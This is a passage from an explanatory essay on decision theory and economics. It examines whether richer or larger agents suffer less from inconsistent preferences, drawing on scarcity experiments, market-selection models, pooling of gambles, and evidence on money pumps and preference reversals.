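| 151 | $6.09 | $4.21 | $4.44 | $5.37 |
| 604 | $6.81 | $5.41 | $5.89 | $5.56 |
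| 2,015 | $6.80 | $5.46 | $6.21 | $5.71 |

The higher earners offered the hotel clearly more every time, while the lower earners' offers never differed significantly. But the difference between the groups was much smaller in the larger samples. In the largest sample, the lower earners offered the hotel 50 cents more and the higher earners offered it $1.34 more. People with less money are probably still inconsistent about beer, but somewhat less so than people with more money.

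Shah and his co-authors attribute this to what people think about when they name a price. When another group was asked what would most influence their price, lower earners were more likely to pick the other things they wouldn't be able to buy, and higher earners were more likely to pick where the beer came from. Someone who weighs a beer against tomorrow's lunch has a standard of comparison that doesn't change with the shop, while someone who isn't worried about lunch has to judge the price by something else, such as the fact that the beer comes from a hotel.

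Another test offered people $50 off a tablet computer if they travelled half an hour to a different store. The tablet was priced at $300, $500 or $1,000. Among higher earners, 86% would make the trip for the cheapest tablet and 58% for the most expensive. Among lower earners, the figures were 78% and 67%. In the large sample the two groups looked much more alike, with falls from 71% to 51% and from 70% to 55%, although a finer analysis by income still found a difference. This matters for the exponent b because people who judge a saving by its percentage will tolerate larger errors on larger purchases. Their mistakes therefore probably grow with what they spend, in which case wealth reduces the loss much more slowly than it does when mistakes have a fixed size.

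Higher and lower earners differ in many ways besides how much money they have, so the researchers also created scarcity themselves. They gave 74 people either 75 or 250 seconds to play a trivia game, then asked how serious a loss ten seconds would feel. People with 250 seconds rated the loss at 8.3 out of 11 after thinking about their time for one round, and at 6.5 after thinking about their time for the whole game. People with 75 seconds gave ratings of 8.3 and 8.8, which did not differ significantly. The experiment was small and tested only time, but it is the only one in the set that assigned scarcity at random.

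Scarcity didn't make people more careful in general. Lower earners were just as likely as higher earners to let an arbitrary number influence what they would pay for an item, and they did no better on a test of reasoning. The effect seems limited to cases where people have only a vague idea of what something is worth.

Another team (Isler, Yilmaz and Dulleck, 2023) repeated the main tests on a larger scale in *Scarcity improves economic valuations when cognitively salient*. They preregistered the study and gave the beer and discount problems to 3,442 people during the COVID-19 pandemic. The usual inconsistencies appeared overall, and they tended to be smaller among people with low incomes, particularly when money worries were on their minds. This makes the basic finding fairly credible. It also fits the absorption view, because richer people are being inconsistent where a mistake costs them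 a beer or $50.

### Consistency and household wealth

A large Dutch experiment points the other way. Choi and colleagues asked 1,182 adults to divide a budget between two accounts 25 times, knowing that only one account would pay out and that each was equally likely. The accounts' relative prices changed from round to round, so the researchers could calculate an efficiency index measuring how consistent each person's choices were. People in the highest income group scored 3.3 percentage points higher than those in the lowest. Richer households in Echenique and colleagues' grocery data had also contradicted themselves less severely.

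The link with wealth was stronger. Among households with similar income, education, occupation and family structure, those whose finances were managed by someone one standard deviation more consistent (roughly 13 points on the index) had 15–19% more wealth. The main estimate, 18%, is based on only 517 households, because the researchers needed both wealth records and an experimental score for the person who managed the finances. Its margin of error runs from about 3% to about 33%.

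Choi and colleagues believe that their experiment measures an ability to make good decisions, and that people with more of it become richer. The link with wealth changed little when they accounted for past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness and how long people expected to live. Accounting for scores on a short reasoning test weakened it slightly.

Even if they are right about the direction, inconsistency can hardly explain the whole gap. The American households wasted roughly a little under 1% of their food spending through inconsistent choices. For losses that small to produce a gap of 18% of a household's wealth, they would have to compound over many years, or the score would have to reflect something broader than consistency. The Dutch figures give some support to the second explanation. More consistent people were more likely to own their homes, which the Dutch tax system rewards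 generously, and they kept less of their wealth in bank accounts. Someone who rents all their life and keeps all their savings in the bank could have perfectly consistent preferences and still end up poorer.

An even plainer example of consistent bad judgement in the experiment is a person who always puts everything into the first account. That person gets a perfect score, although in many rounds the second account is cheaper and just as likely to pay. The researchers calculated a stricter score that penalises such choices, and the average fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Oddly, the stricter score did not help predict wealth any better.

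The link could also run from wealth to consistency. In the USC Schaeffer Center's *Poverty and decision making*, the economist Leandro Carvalho points out that three explanations are hard to tell apart: poverty might cause bad decisions, bad decisions might cause poverty, or people with greater cognitive ability might both decide better and earn more. Testing whether money affects consistency requires giving similar people different amounts of money, or at least observing them when they have different amounts.

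### The days around payday

In *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) compared people surveyed shortly before payday with people surveyed shortly after. They recruited 3,821 Americans with household incomes of $40,000 or less, found out when each expected to be paid, and randomly assigned them to the two groups. The people surveyed before payday typically had about a third less in the bank. Their median spending over the previous week was 20% lower in one round of the study and 33% lower in the other.

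A subgroup of 1,119 people made the same kind of choices as the Dutch participants. Their average efficiency index was 0.85 both before and after payday. Given the margin of error, any true difference is probably no more than about two points in either direction, which is smaller than the 3.3-point gap between the highest and lowest Dutch income groups. The researchers found no significant difference on the stricter score either, or in how consistently people chose between earlier and later rewards.

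When people divided $500 between an earlier and a later payment, those waiting for payday were more strongly drawn to the earlier payment if it would come that day. Economists call this pattern present bias, and it often leads people to reverse their own plans. But the same people were no more inclined than anyone else to put off a tedious survey, whereas one would expect more delay if they had simply become impatient. Carvalho and colleagues think they were just short of cash. An observer who saw only their choices about money could easily mistake this shortage for a conflict in their preferences.

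A few hundred dollars more or less doesn't seem to change how consistent people are, which makes it harder to explain the Dutch result as an effect of money on consistency. Carvalho and colleagues also found a link between consistency and assets, and they regard the two studies as compatible because the Dutch study concerns how consistency affects wealth, while theirs concerns how money affects consistency. Their study is limited, though, because everyone in it was fairly poor and those waiting for payday knew the money was coming. Being short of money for a week is different from being poor for twenty years, and neither group had nearly enough to stop thinking about prices.

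Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues argue in *Scarcity and Cognitive Function around Payday* that shortage near payday burdens people's minds more and affects their behaviour. The same team had reported in 2013 that Indian sugarcane farmers did worse on a test of mental control before the harvest, when money was tight, than after it. On Carvalho and colleagues' reading of the data, the farmers took 19% longer to respond before the harvest. When Carvalho and colleagues gave a version of the test to 2,723 Americans, they found practically no difference around payday. Scarcity may both make people attend more closely to prices and tire them out, in which case its overall effect on consistency could go either way.

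### How far to trust the scores

All these comparisons assume that a consistency score measures something lasting about a person. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, tested this assumption with eight datasets covering more than 1,600 participants. They measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the differences between people's scores are entirely real and 0 means that they are entirely noise. Reliability below 0.75 is usually considered less than good. When they split each Dutch participant's choices into two halves and scored them separately, the reliability of the efficiency index was about 0.50. Scores based on all 25 choices should be somewhat more reliable.

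Nitsch and colleagues let some participants go back and revise their choices, and the scores became no more reliable, so carelessness doesn't seem to be the problem. They suspect instead that most people are quite consistent and so don't differ enough for the test to tell them apart. The average for everyone predicts a person's next score roughly twice as accurately as that person's previous score does.

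Supermarket scores are even less reliable. When Chen and colleagues compared the same Chinese shoppers over different two-year periods, their scores correlated at only 0.11 to 0.19. They also shuffled each shopper's spending pattern at random across the months. Only 23% of people were clearly more consistent than their shuffled version when buying meat and vegetables, compared with 77% in the investment experiment.

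This partly explains why shoppers' scores in the experiment didn't predict their scores in the shop. If the reliabilities are about 0.5 and 0.15, two scores that measured exactly the same ability would correlate at only √(0.5 × 0.15), or about 0.27. Chen and colleagues found a correlation below 0.1. Measurement noise could hide a weak relationship, but a strong one should have shown up, so the result counts against the idea that the Dutch experiment measured a general ability to choose well.

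Noise in the scores usually weakens a correlation, so the true link between consistency and wealth could be stronger than the Dutch estimate, but with only 517 households, noise also makes that estimate less certain. Noise affects the payday result less because that study compares the averages of two large groups, and errors in individual scores mostly cancel out in an average.

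## Losses repeated over many decisions

An agent's spare resources may cover the loss from an inconsistency this year, but the loss may recur next year, and an agent that makes many decisions may suffer it thousands of times. How serious this becomes depends mostly on whether each loss is a fixed amount or a share of what the agent has at the time.

### Losses that add and losses that multiply

If each decision costs a fixed sum c, then n decisions cost nc. Someone who makes the $150 taxi tour once a week loses $7,800 a year, or $78,000 in ten years. If each decision instead costs a fraction f of the agent's wealth, the agent is left with a fraction

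(1 − f)^n

of what it started with. When f is 0.01%, or £1 in every £10,000, ten thousand decisions leave about 37%. Half the wealth has gone after about 6,900.

For an agent with no income, a fixed loss is worse than a proportional one. Someone with £10,000 who loses £1 on each of ten thousand decisions ends up with nothing, while someone who loses 0.01% each time still has about £3,700, because their losses shrink with their wealth. Growth reverses this. Suppose an agent has £100,000, which would grow by 5% a year if it made no mistakes. The table shows how much it has after various periods, as a percentage of what it would have had without the losses.

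| Years | Loses £1,000 a year | Loses 1% of its wealth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 90% |
| 50 | 82% | 61% |
| 100 | 80% | 37% |
| 200 | 80% | 13% |

The agent that loses £1,000 a year never falls below 80%. If it starts with W₀ and grows at a rate g, its wealth after n years is

(W₀ − c/g)(1 + g)^n + c/g

so in the long run, losing £1,000 every year sets it back about as much as losing £20,000 on the first day. Someone who starts with only £15,000 is in a different position. They gain £750 in the first year and lose £1,000, and their money runs out in the twenty-ninth year. Growth can outrun a fixed loss, then, but only for an agent that is rich enough to begin with, which supports the absorption view.

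The loss scales with wealth raised to an exponent, which is 0 for the £1,000 loss and 1 for the 1% loss. If the loss starts at £1,000 and grows with the square root of wealth, the agent ends up with about 64% of what it could have had. The percentage shortfall eventually levels off for any exponent below 1, provided the agent starts rich enough and its wealth keeps growing, but it keeps increasing if the exponent is 1 or more.

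Some inconsistencies can also cost an agent money more often than others. Armstrong (2009), in *Money pumping*, points out that an agent with cyclic preferences can lose money again immediately, whereas an agent whose preferences violate independence, as in the Allais paradox, loses money only once per new lottery. Each loss is a fixed sum, and people who have paid a few times may learn to refuse such trades.

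An investment fund would suffer a proportional loss, for example, if two committees took turns managing it and each sold what the other had bought. If the dealing costs were 0.1% of the fund every month, after 20 years the fund would be 21% smaller than it would have been without them.

### Falling behind while getting richer

An agent can suffer a proportional loss every year without becoming poorer. Suppose one fund grows at a continuous rate of 2% a year and another at 3%. After 69 years the first has grown to four times its original size and the second to eight times, so the first has halved relative to the second. The time this halving takes is ln 2 divided by the gap between the growth rates, so with a gap of a tenth of a percentage point it takes nearly 700 years.

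Someone saving for a comfortable retirement has no reason to mind that a neighbour's savings are growing faster. They might mind if both want to buy the same piece of land, since the price depends on what the other bidder can pay. Even without a rival, slower growth matters to an agent whose goals depend on the final total. If a foundation invests for 69 years and then spends everything on saving lives at a constant cost, it will save about half as many people if its investments grow one percentage point a year slower.

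An agent's inconsistency puts it at a competitive disadvantage only if its competitors are less wasteful. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes the economist Armen Alchian, who made a similar point about firms in 1950. He compared competition to a race in which "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf." A company could waste 1% of its wealth every year without falling behind rivals that waste the same share.

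### How poor forecasters lose their share

Economists have studied relative decline most closely in financial markets. Their *market selection hypothesis* is that traders who misjudge the future lose wealth to traders who judge it correctly, until the good forecasters own almost everything.

*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) explains this with a simple betting market. Suppose Nora and Tom bet on a fair coin. Nora correctly puts the chance of heads at 50%, while Tom puts it at 60% and never changes his mind. In each round they can buy tickets that pay £1 on heads and tickets that pay £1 on tails. Both have logarithmic utility and are equally patient, so they save the same fraction of their wealth and divide it between the two tickets in line with their beliefs. Tom puts 60% of what he saves on heads and 40% on tails.

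The price of a ticket is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. If they start with equal wealth, the heads ticket costs 55p. Tom put 60% on heads and Nora put 50%, so his wealth relative to hers rises by 20% each time the coin lands heads and falls by 20% each time it lands tails. One head and one tail leave him with 1.2 × 0.8, or 96%, of his previous relative wealth. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, he has 13p for every £1 of Nora's. He needs at least 56 heads to be ahead at that point, which has a probability of about 14%.

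When both traders are wrong, the less mistaken one wins. If Nora had put the chance of heads at 70%, Tom would have ended up with nearly all the money, and the price of the heads ticket would have settled near 60p instead of the correct 50p.

Earlier work by Blume and Easley had shown that accurate forecasters need not prosper most if everyone follows the same fixed savings rule and nobody invests as if they had logarithmic utility. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let the traders choose how much to save. He proved that, if they all discount the future at the same rate, those who make inaccurate predictions lose out to those who make accurate ones. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to a much wider class of economies. The main conditions are:

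- Markets are complete, which means that people can trade on every possible event.
- The economy's total resources stay within fixed limits, neither growing for ever nor shrinking towards zero.
- The traders all discount the future at the same rate.

Under the first two conditions, a trader's long-run fate depends only on patience and beliefs, and attitudes to risk don't matter. When the same chances apply in every period and beliefs are fixed, as with the coin, each trader has a survival index

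s = ln β − Σ p ln(p/q)

where β is the discount factor, meaning the weight the trader gives to the next period relative to this one. The sum runs over the possible events, p is the true probability of each, and q is the trader's belief. It is zero for Nora and about 0.02 for Tom. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market eventually consumes almost nothing.

Tom's beliefs about the coin are inaccurate but coherent. He would pay 60p for a heads ticket and 40p for a tails ticket, exactly £1 in total, so nobody can make a Dutch book against him. The models of Sandroni and of Blume and Easley contain only coherent traders, like Tom. *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (Blume and Easley, 2010) states the hypothesis itself as a claim about expected utility maximisers. The results show how a small, persistent disadvantage can grow into an almost total loss of relative wealth,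 but not that incoherence creates such a disadvantage.

### When the worse forecaster wins

If Tom is more patient than Nora, he can end up richer despite his mistake. In this example, the discount factor is also the fraction of wealth that a trader saves in each round. Suppose Tom saves 98% and Nora saves 95%. His index is about −0.041, which is higher than hers at about −0.051, so he ends up with nearly all the wealth.

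Much the same could be true of an incoherent agent. Suppose two foundations earn 5% a year, and one of them also wastes 0.1% of its wealth through inconsistent choices. If the wasteful one gives away 3% of its wealth each year while the other gives away 4%, its wealth still grows 0.9 percentage points a year faster. Differences in saving this large are common and can easily hide a small cost of incoherence.

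Incomplete markets create another exception. Blume and Easley describe a case in which some traders are too optimistic about an asset and push up its price. Traders with accurate beliefs see that saving now earns a poor return, so they consume more and save less. This choice is right by their own standards, but it shrinks their wealth.

Selection may also fail if the economy grows without limit. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) shows that selection works if either total resources or traders' relative risk aversion stays within bounds, but that the result doesn't extend much further. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) reports that even slight differences in preferences can let an investor with badly mistaken beliefs dominate the market.

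Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, found that poor forecasters can survive even when everyone has the same preferences. In the standard model, a single number determines both how much people dislike risk and how willing they are to postpone spending when returns look good. Borovička used preferences that let the two vary independently. A trader with mistaken beliefs who has lost most of their wealth thinks the market's prices are wrong and expects to earn a great deal by betting against them. If the trader is willing enough to postpone spending, this expectation leads them to save more. Borovička's 2013 version of the paper describes such a trader as able to "outsave" their own extinction. Optimists have a further advantage because they hold more of the risky assets, which pay more on average.

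QuantEcon's online lecture on this work, *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, shows that both traders can survive only if their risk aversion is greater than the inverse of a number measuring their willingness to postpone spending. In one example, an optimist can recover from near-extinction if that number is 1.5 and risk aversion is above about 1.45. If the number is 0.5, risk aversion has to be above 9.56. Borovička considers many of the combinations that allow survival realistic, so this exception could be important.

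Even when selection works, it can take a very long time. QuantEcon simulates the standard model with one accurate trader and one who is slightly too optimistic about growth. If they start out equal, the accurate trader has a 76% chance of being ahead after 200 periods and a 99% chance after 2,000. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* also finds the process "excessively slow" with realistic numbers. A similarly small disadvantage from incoherence might not noticeably reduce an agent's relative wealth within a human lifetime.

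### Coherent losers and incoherent survivors

Long-run wealth depends on the average *logarithm* of growth, which not every coherent agent tries to maximise. The Kelly rule maximises long-run growth. For repeated bets at even odds on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the rule is to stake 20% of one's wealth on heads each time. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, a bettor who follows it has about 7.5 times their original wealth.

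A coherent agent that values every extra pound equally stakes everything on every toss, because that gives the highest expected wealth. After ten tosses, it has a 0.6% chance of having 1,024 times its original wealth, and otherwise it has nothing. An incoherent bettor who, for no reason, alternates between staking 15% and 25% of their wealth will almost certainly be richer than this agent. If 60 of 100 tosses land heads, spread evenly between the two stakes, the bettor ends up with about 6.6 times their original wealth.

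The all-or-nothing agent has made no mistake by its own standards, because it thinks the tiny chance of a fortune is worth the risk. Blume and Easley also find that some rational traders lose their wealth to traders whose investment rules are not rational. So an agent's survival in a market is poor evidence that it is coherent.

Inconsistency still costs the wavering bettor money. Their wealth grows only about 0.13% more slowly per toss than the steady bettor's, because both stakes are close to the best one. But their errors grow in proportion to their wealth, so the loss compounds. After 1,000 tosses they typically have only about 27% of what the steady bettor has.

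A few economists have put traders with non-standard preferences into these models. Blume and Easley describe work by Condie on traders who consider a set of probabilities and judge each investment by the worst of them. No single probability assignment fits all of such a trader's choices. If the economy as a whole carries no risk, these traders can hold safe assets and survive beside expected-utility traders with accurate beliefs. If it does carry risk, someone has to bear it and earns a return. Traders who stay safe miss that return, and those who accept some risk behave like pessimists with mistaken beliefs. Both groups' shares shrink towards zero, provided the true probability lies well inside their set of probabilities.

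Easley and Yang (2015), in *Loss aversion, survival and asset prices*, studied investors who mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. These investors lose out if their portfolios are further than their competitors' from the fastest-growing portfolio, which is the one an investor with logarithmic utility would hold. This is closer to a test of incoherence than the results about forecasters are, but loss aversion would give these investors an advantage if it brought their portfolios closer than their competitors' to the fastest-growing one.

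### Pooling many gambles

Facing many decisions can also make an agent behave more coherently. Armstrong (2009), in *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, considers an agent that satisfies completeness, transitivity and continuity but may violate independence. He shows that if the agent considers enough separate gambles together, it must accept nearly all the favourable ones, much as an expected-utility maximiser would.

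Without the independence axiom, the agent's choices may not fit any utility function, so Armstrong has to assume a scale of value in advance. He also assumes that the agent never prefers a gamble to receiving its average for certain, and that it values a gamble almost as highly as its average when the standard deviation is small enough compared with the average. The gambles must be statistically independent, each with an average of at least some fixed positive amount β and a standard deviation below some limit K.

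The proof is easiest to follow when every gamble has the same average. The total of n gambles then averages nβ, but its standard deviation is below K√n, because the variances of independent gambles add. The ratio of spread to average is therefore less than

K√n / nβ = K / (β√n)

which shrinks towards zero as n grows. With enough gambles, the agent values the whole collection at nearly nβ. If it refused a tenth of them, the rest would average only 0.9nβ, and it would value them at no more than that. So it does better by its own standards to accept more. The same argument works for any other fraction, however small, if n is large enough.

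A commenter on Armstrong's post gives the example of someone who won't risk $1 on an even chance of winning $2.50, but would make 50 such bets in a row. A single bet gains 75 cents on average, with a standard deviation of $1.75, and the bettor loses half the time. Fifty independent bets gain $37.50 on average, with a standard deviation of only $12.37. The bettor loses money overall only if they win 14 or fewer bets, which has a probability of about 0.13%. If they treat a gamble as nearly certain once its standard deviation is less than a third of its average gain, they need at least 50 of these bets.

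Pooling has the same effect on the choices in the Allais paradox. Someone may prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but 50 independent gambles of this kind pay $225 million on average. A person who took all 50 would end up with less than the guaranteed $50 million only by winning fewer than ten, which practically never happens. Anyone who expected to face all 50 choices would probably take the gamble each time, and the appeal of certainty, which caused the inconsistency, would have almost no influence.

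Armstrong uses insurance to show where this stops. An agent of the kind he describes would probably insure its health but not its household appliances, although both policies cost more than they pay out on average. Suppose a warranty costs £30 a year and covers a 5% chance of a £300 repair. Over 40 years, someone with ten appliances would pay £12,000 for the warranties, while the repairs would cost about £6,000 on average and would hardly ever reach £12,000. A serious illness may happen only once, so its cost would not average out in this way, however many appliances the person owned.

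Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, makes a related argument about risk-weighted expected utility, Lara Buchak's theory that lets people give extra weight to bad outcomes. Thoma argues that, on common assumptions about how rational people plan, they should be guided by their attitudes to long courses of action. The theory then recommends roughly what expected utility theory does. This depends on people considering their decisions together. Someone who considers each warranty separately may keep buying them for 40 years.

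### Gambles that rise and fall together

If all 50 of the $1 bets depend on the same coin toss, the average gain is still $37.50, but the standard deviation is now $87.50. The bettor wins $125 or loses $50, with equal probability. Anyone who disliked the original bet has no reason to like this one, since it is the same bet with everything multiplied by 50.

A weaker connection also limits the benefit. Suppose every pair of bets has a correlation of 0.1, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always win or lose together. The standard deviation of 50 bets is then about $30, or 80% of the average gain, compared with 33% for independent bets. In general the ratio of spread to average is

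(K/β) × √((1 + (n − 1)r) / n)

where r is the correlation and K is now the standard deviation of each bet. As n grows, this approaches (K/β)√r instead of zero. With these numbers it never falls below about 74%, even after a million bets. An insurer with thousands of houses on one flood plain has this problem, as does an investor whose decisions all rely on the same forecast. Wider reach makes such an agent more coherent only if it also brings decisions that don't depend on the same things.

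Armstrong's limit on the size of each gamble matters too, because an agent that grows richer often raises its stakes. Suppose somebody repeatedly bets their whole wealth on an even chance of gaining 60% or losing 50%. Each bet gains 5% on average, but a win followed by a loss leaves them 20% poorer. After 25 wins and 25 losses, they have about 0.4% of their original wealth. Making more of these bets therefore makes a loss more likely, even though each is independent and favourable on average.

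Pooling also does not help with preference cycles, which Armstrong rules out by assuming transitivity. Fifty laps of the taxi tour cost 50 times as much as one.

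## Exploitation by others as an agent's dealings widen

The traveller on the taxi tour loses $50 a ride to drivers who charge everyone the same fare. Someone who knew the traveller's preferences were circular could charge more, and could wait at each stop to secure the next ride. An agent that deals in more things with more people has more ways for its preferences to conflict, and more people might notice the conflicts. Wider reach could therefore increase the agent's losses from incoherence even if its reasoning gets no worse.

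### How quickly cycles multiply

An agent with n options has n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 sets of three, and each set could form a preference cycle. If the agent tossed a coin to decide which option it preferred in each pair, every set of three would have eight equally likely patterns of preference. Two of the eight are cycles, so on average a quarter of the sets would be cycles.

Hardly anyone chooses that badly. Suppose the agent has a consistent ranking but gets each pair backwards with probability e, independently of the others. If the true order is A, B, C, a cycle appears when only the comparison of A with C is backwards, or when only that comparison is right. These cases have probabilities e(1 − e)² and e²(1 − e), which sum to e(1 − e). With 1% of pairs backwards, just under 1% of sets of three options form cycles.

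| Options | Pairs | Sets of three | Cycles if choices are random | Cycles if 1% of pairs are backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 30 | about 1 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 40,425 | about 1,600 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 | about 42 million | about 1.6 million |

Ten times as many options bring roughly a thousand times as many cycles, but the problem is less serious than that increase suggests. With a hundred options, all 1,600 cycles come from about 50 backwards pairs, so an agent that corrected those pairs would have no cycles left. People are also most likely to mix up options they like almost equally, and nobody pays much to swap one such option for another. An exploiter who can keep repeating one cycle doesn't need a second, so the extra cycles matter mainly if the agent learns to refuse the first or if the exploiter can supply only certain goods.

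### What an exploiter needs

A cycle that nobody uses costs nothing. Bales argues that for exploitation to be likely, other people must know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and be able to. If the preferences concern a rare mineral, for example, only someone with access to the mineral can profit from them. Wider dealings make all of this more likely, since every trade reveals something about the agent's preferences and every new trading partner may have the right goods. (Bales adds that an adversary who obtained an AI system's source code might find exploitation easier.)

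Ordinary events can trigger some inconsistencies without an exploiter, but as Bales points out, this is a reason to fix only those likely to arise by chance. An adversary can seek out the others. A company whose preferences form a cycle involving Peruvian zinc might never run into it by chance, but a trader who knew about the cycle could arrange offers to exploit it.

Bales also notes that most real exploitation has nothing to do with inconsistent preferences. Employers use economic power, fraudsters lie, investors trade on better information, and states threaten each other. A thief who can't offer the last trade in a company's preference cycle can still send it a fake invoice. An agent that becomes coherent may therefore lose some of the money it saves to the same people through other kinds of exploitation.

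Richer agents are more tempting targets because an exploiter has to study a target before making any money from it. Suppose it costs £10,000 to find a flaw that lets an exploiter take 0.1% of the target's resources. An agent with £1 million would yield only £1,000, which doesn't cover the cost, while one with £100 million would yield £100,000. The poorer agent therefore loses nothing and the richer one loses 0.1%, even though their preferences are equally incoherent.

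The effect is stronger if an agent has many flaws and some are harder to find than others. Suppose the easiest flaw costs £1,000 to find, the next £2,000, the next £3,000 and so on, and each lets an exploiter take 0.01% of the agent's resources.

| Target's resources | Value of each flaw | Flaws worth finding | Total loss | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10 million | £1,000 | 1 | £1,000 | 0.01% |
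| £100 million | £10,000 | 10 | £100,000 | 0.1% |
| £1 billion | £100,000 | 100 | £10 million | 1% |

The scaling exponent in this example is 2, because the number of flaws worth finding and the value of each both grow in proportion to wealth. The figures are invented, and a real agent would eventually run out of flaws, after which the exponent would fall to 1. A rich target could also pay for the same search and fix the flaws it found. Still, this is probably the most plausible way for a richer agent to lose a larger share of its wealth, so it matters whether anyone has observed such exploitation.

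### Looking for money pumps

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, searched the research literature for evidence that inconsistent people lose money. Their search for money pumps and Dutch books involving intransitive preferences found 107 articles, none of which described a person being repeatedly exploited through a cycle of three or more options.

They found slightly more on *preference reversals*, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on another. In a well-known example, one bet has a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1. The other has an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people would rather play the safer bet but ask a higher price for the one with the bigger prize.

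Suppose somebody prefers ticket A to ticket B but values A at $3 and B at $5. They start with $2 and buy B for $5, which leaves them $3 in debt. Because they prefer A, they swap B for it, and then sell A for $3. This clears the debt, but they have no ticket and have lost their original $2.

Out of 1,036 articles on preference reversals and the rule they break, Arkes and colleagues found only four that tested whether people lost anything to exploiting trades. These were experiments by Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985); Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*; Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003); and Cherry and Shogren (2007). In each, the experimenters made the trades themselves and watched what people did next.

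| Experiment | Before exploitation | After exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Chu and Chu, at most two trades | 39 reversals | 5 reversals |
| Chu and Chu, no limit on trades | 55 reversals | 1 reversal, after three trades |
| Cherry, Crocker and Shogren | Reversal rate of 33% | About half that after three rounds, under 5% after nine |
| Cherry and Shogren | 54 participants | 2 participants still reversing after three rounds |
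| Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien | Few reversals | Just as many, but each cost 39% less on average |

Most people stopped reversing their preferences after losing money a few times. They learned less reliably when nobody exploited them. In one set of auctions, reversals became much rarer over five rounds. In another experiment with real money, they were as common after six rounds as at the start. In a third, market experience removed the usual reversal but made the opposite one more common.

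Arkes and colleagues also looked for losses from other inconsistencies. They checked hundreds of studies in which people chose differently when the same facts were worded differently, and found only a few negotiation exercises with even an indirect loss, such as a lower course grade. None of 200 publications showed a loss when people changed their preference between two options because a third became available. They then asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. The researchers suggested ten studies, but only one seemed worth a closer look, and its bets were hypothetical.

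Arkes and colleagues caution that a lack of evidence for costs isn't evidence that there are none. Many researchers assumed the costs were obvious and never measured them, while others may have looked, found nothing and not published. The review is more convincing about blatant money pumps, because a researcher who found one would have had good reason to publish it. It is probably weaker evidence about less obvious losses, because an hour-long experiment can't detect them.

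In one study from the review, Berg, Eckel and Johnson gave more than 800 people 72 decision problems. Those who violated expected utility theory and were inconsistent over time earned more on average, even after the researchers allowed for attitudes to risk. This is weak evidence that incoherence helped, since average earnings may not be what every participant wanted, but it makes it harder to argue that inconsistent people must do worse.

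### Whether a large agent would learn as quickly

In the laboratory, the same person makes every trade and sees the loss within minutes. In a large organisation, different people may make the trades, and the loss may take longer to notice. Suppose a furniture maker's factory sells timber offcuts for £5 a bundle while its toy workshop, in another town, buys similar offcuts for £8. A trader who buys from one and sells to the other makes £3 a bundle. Each manager sees an ordinary trade at a normal price, and nobody in the company sees both. If the contracts come up for renewal once a year, the company needs three years to gain three rounds of experience.

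Experimenters take the money quickly and openly, but a trader who regularly profits from an inconsistency would do better to take a little at a time and avoid drawing attention to it.

Large organisations have accountants, auditors and, often, someone whose job is to compare prices across departments. A price difference that costs a household £3 may cost a company £3 million, so the company has more reason to look for it. But the company may also face many more inconsistencies. If an agent has to lose three times before it corrects each pair of options it ranks backwards, and correcting one pair never helps it correct another, then 50 backwards pairs among a hundred options would lead to 150 losses. With a thousand options and the same share of pairs backwards, it would have about 5,000 such pairs and suffer about 15,000 losses.

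Even learning this slow limits a loss that would otherwise continue indefinitely. The experiments therefore suggest that a large agent is unlikely to repeat the same visible cycle forever. They are much weaker evidence that an agent will limit its losses if it keeps meeting new offers, or if nobody adds those losses up.

### Sellers who undercut one another

Competition among people who would like to exploit an inconsistent buyer may also give that buyer some protection. In a lecture, *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, the economist David Laibson (2018) imagines someone who believes that eating an apple will save their life and who would pay $10 million for one. The mistake costs them nothing, because shops sell apples to everyone at the same price. If they believed that only apples from Laibson's own farm would save them, and he knew it, he could charge them the $10 million.

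His main example is a man named Naif who must live on a fixed supply of goods for three days. Each day, Naif cares twice as much about that day's consumption as about each later day's. On day one he therefore cares equally about days two and three, and he wrongly assumes he still will on day two. He starts with 3 units for day one, 2 for day two and 1 for day three. His utility from each day is the logarithm of what he consumes.

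| Naif's units for days one, two and three | Only one trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After trading on day one | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After trading on day two | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

On day one, Naif wants to even out his units across the last two days, and a trader with no competitors charges him for the exchange. On day two he wants more immediately, so he pays to undo most of the change. He ends with less on every day, and the trader has taken about a third of a unit out of six. When traders compete, one who offers bad terms loses the business to another. In this example, Naif can then exchange a unit for one day for exactly one unit for any other, so he makes the same pointless changes but ends with the units he started with.

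Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a general version of this result. In Naif's case, for example, every trade at competitive prices gives him goods worth as much as those he hands over, so the goods he has consumed and those he still owns are together always worth six units. Less of everything would be worth less than six, so no series of trades can leave him with less of everything. The theorem covers people with almost any pattern of impatience and any beliefs about their own future behaviour, as long as their utility is a sum of separate amounts for each period. It doesn't cover a preference cycle at a single moment, though sellers would presumably undercut each other in that case too.

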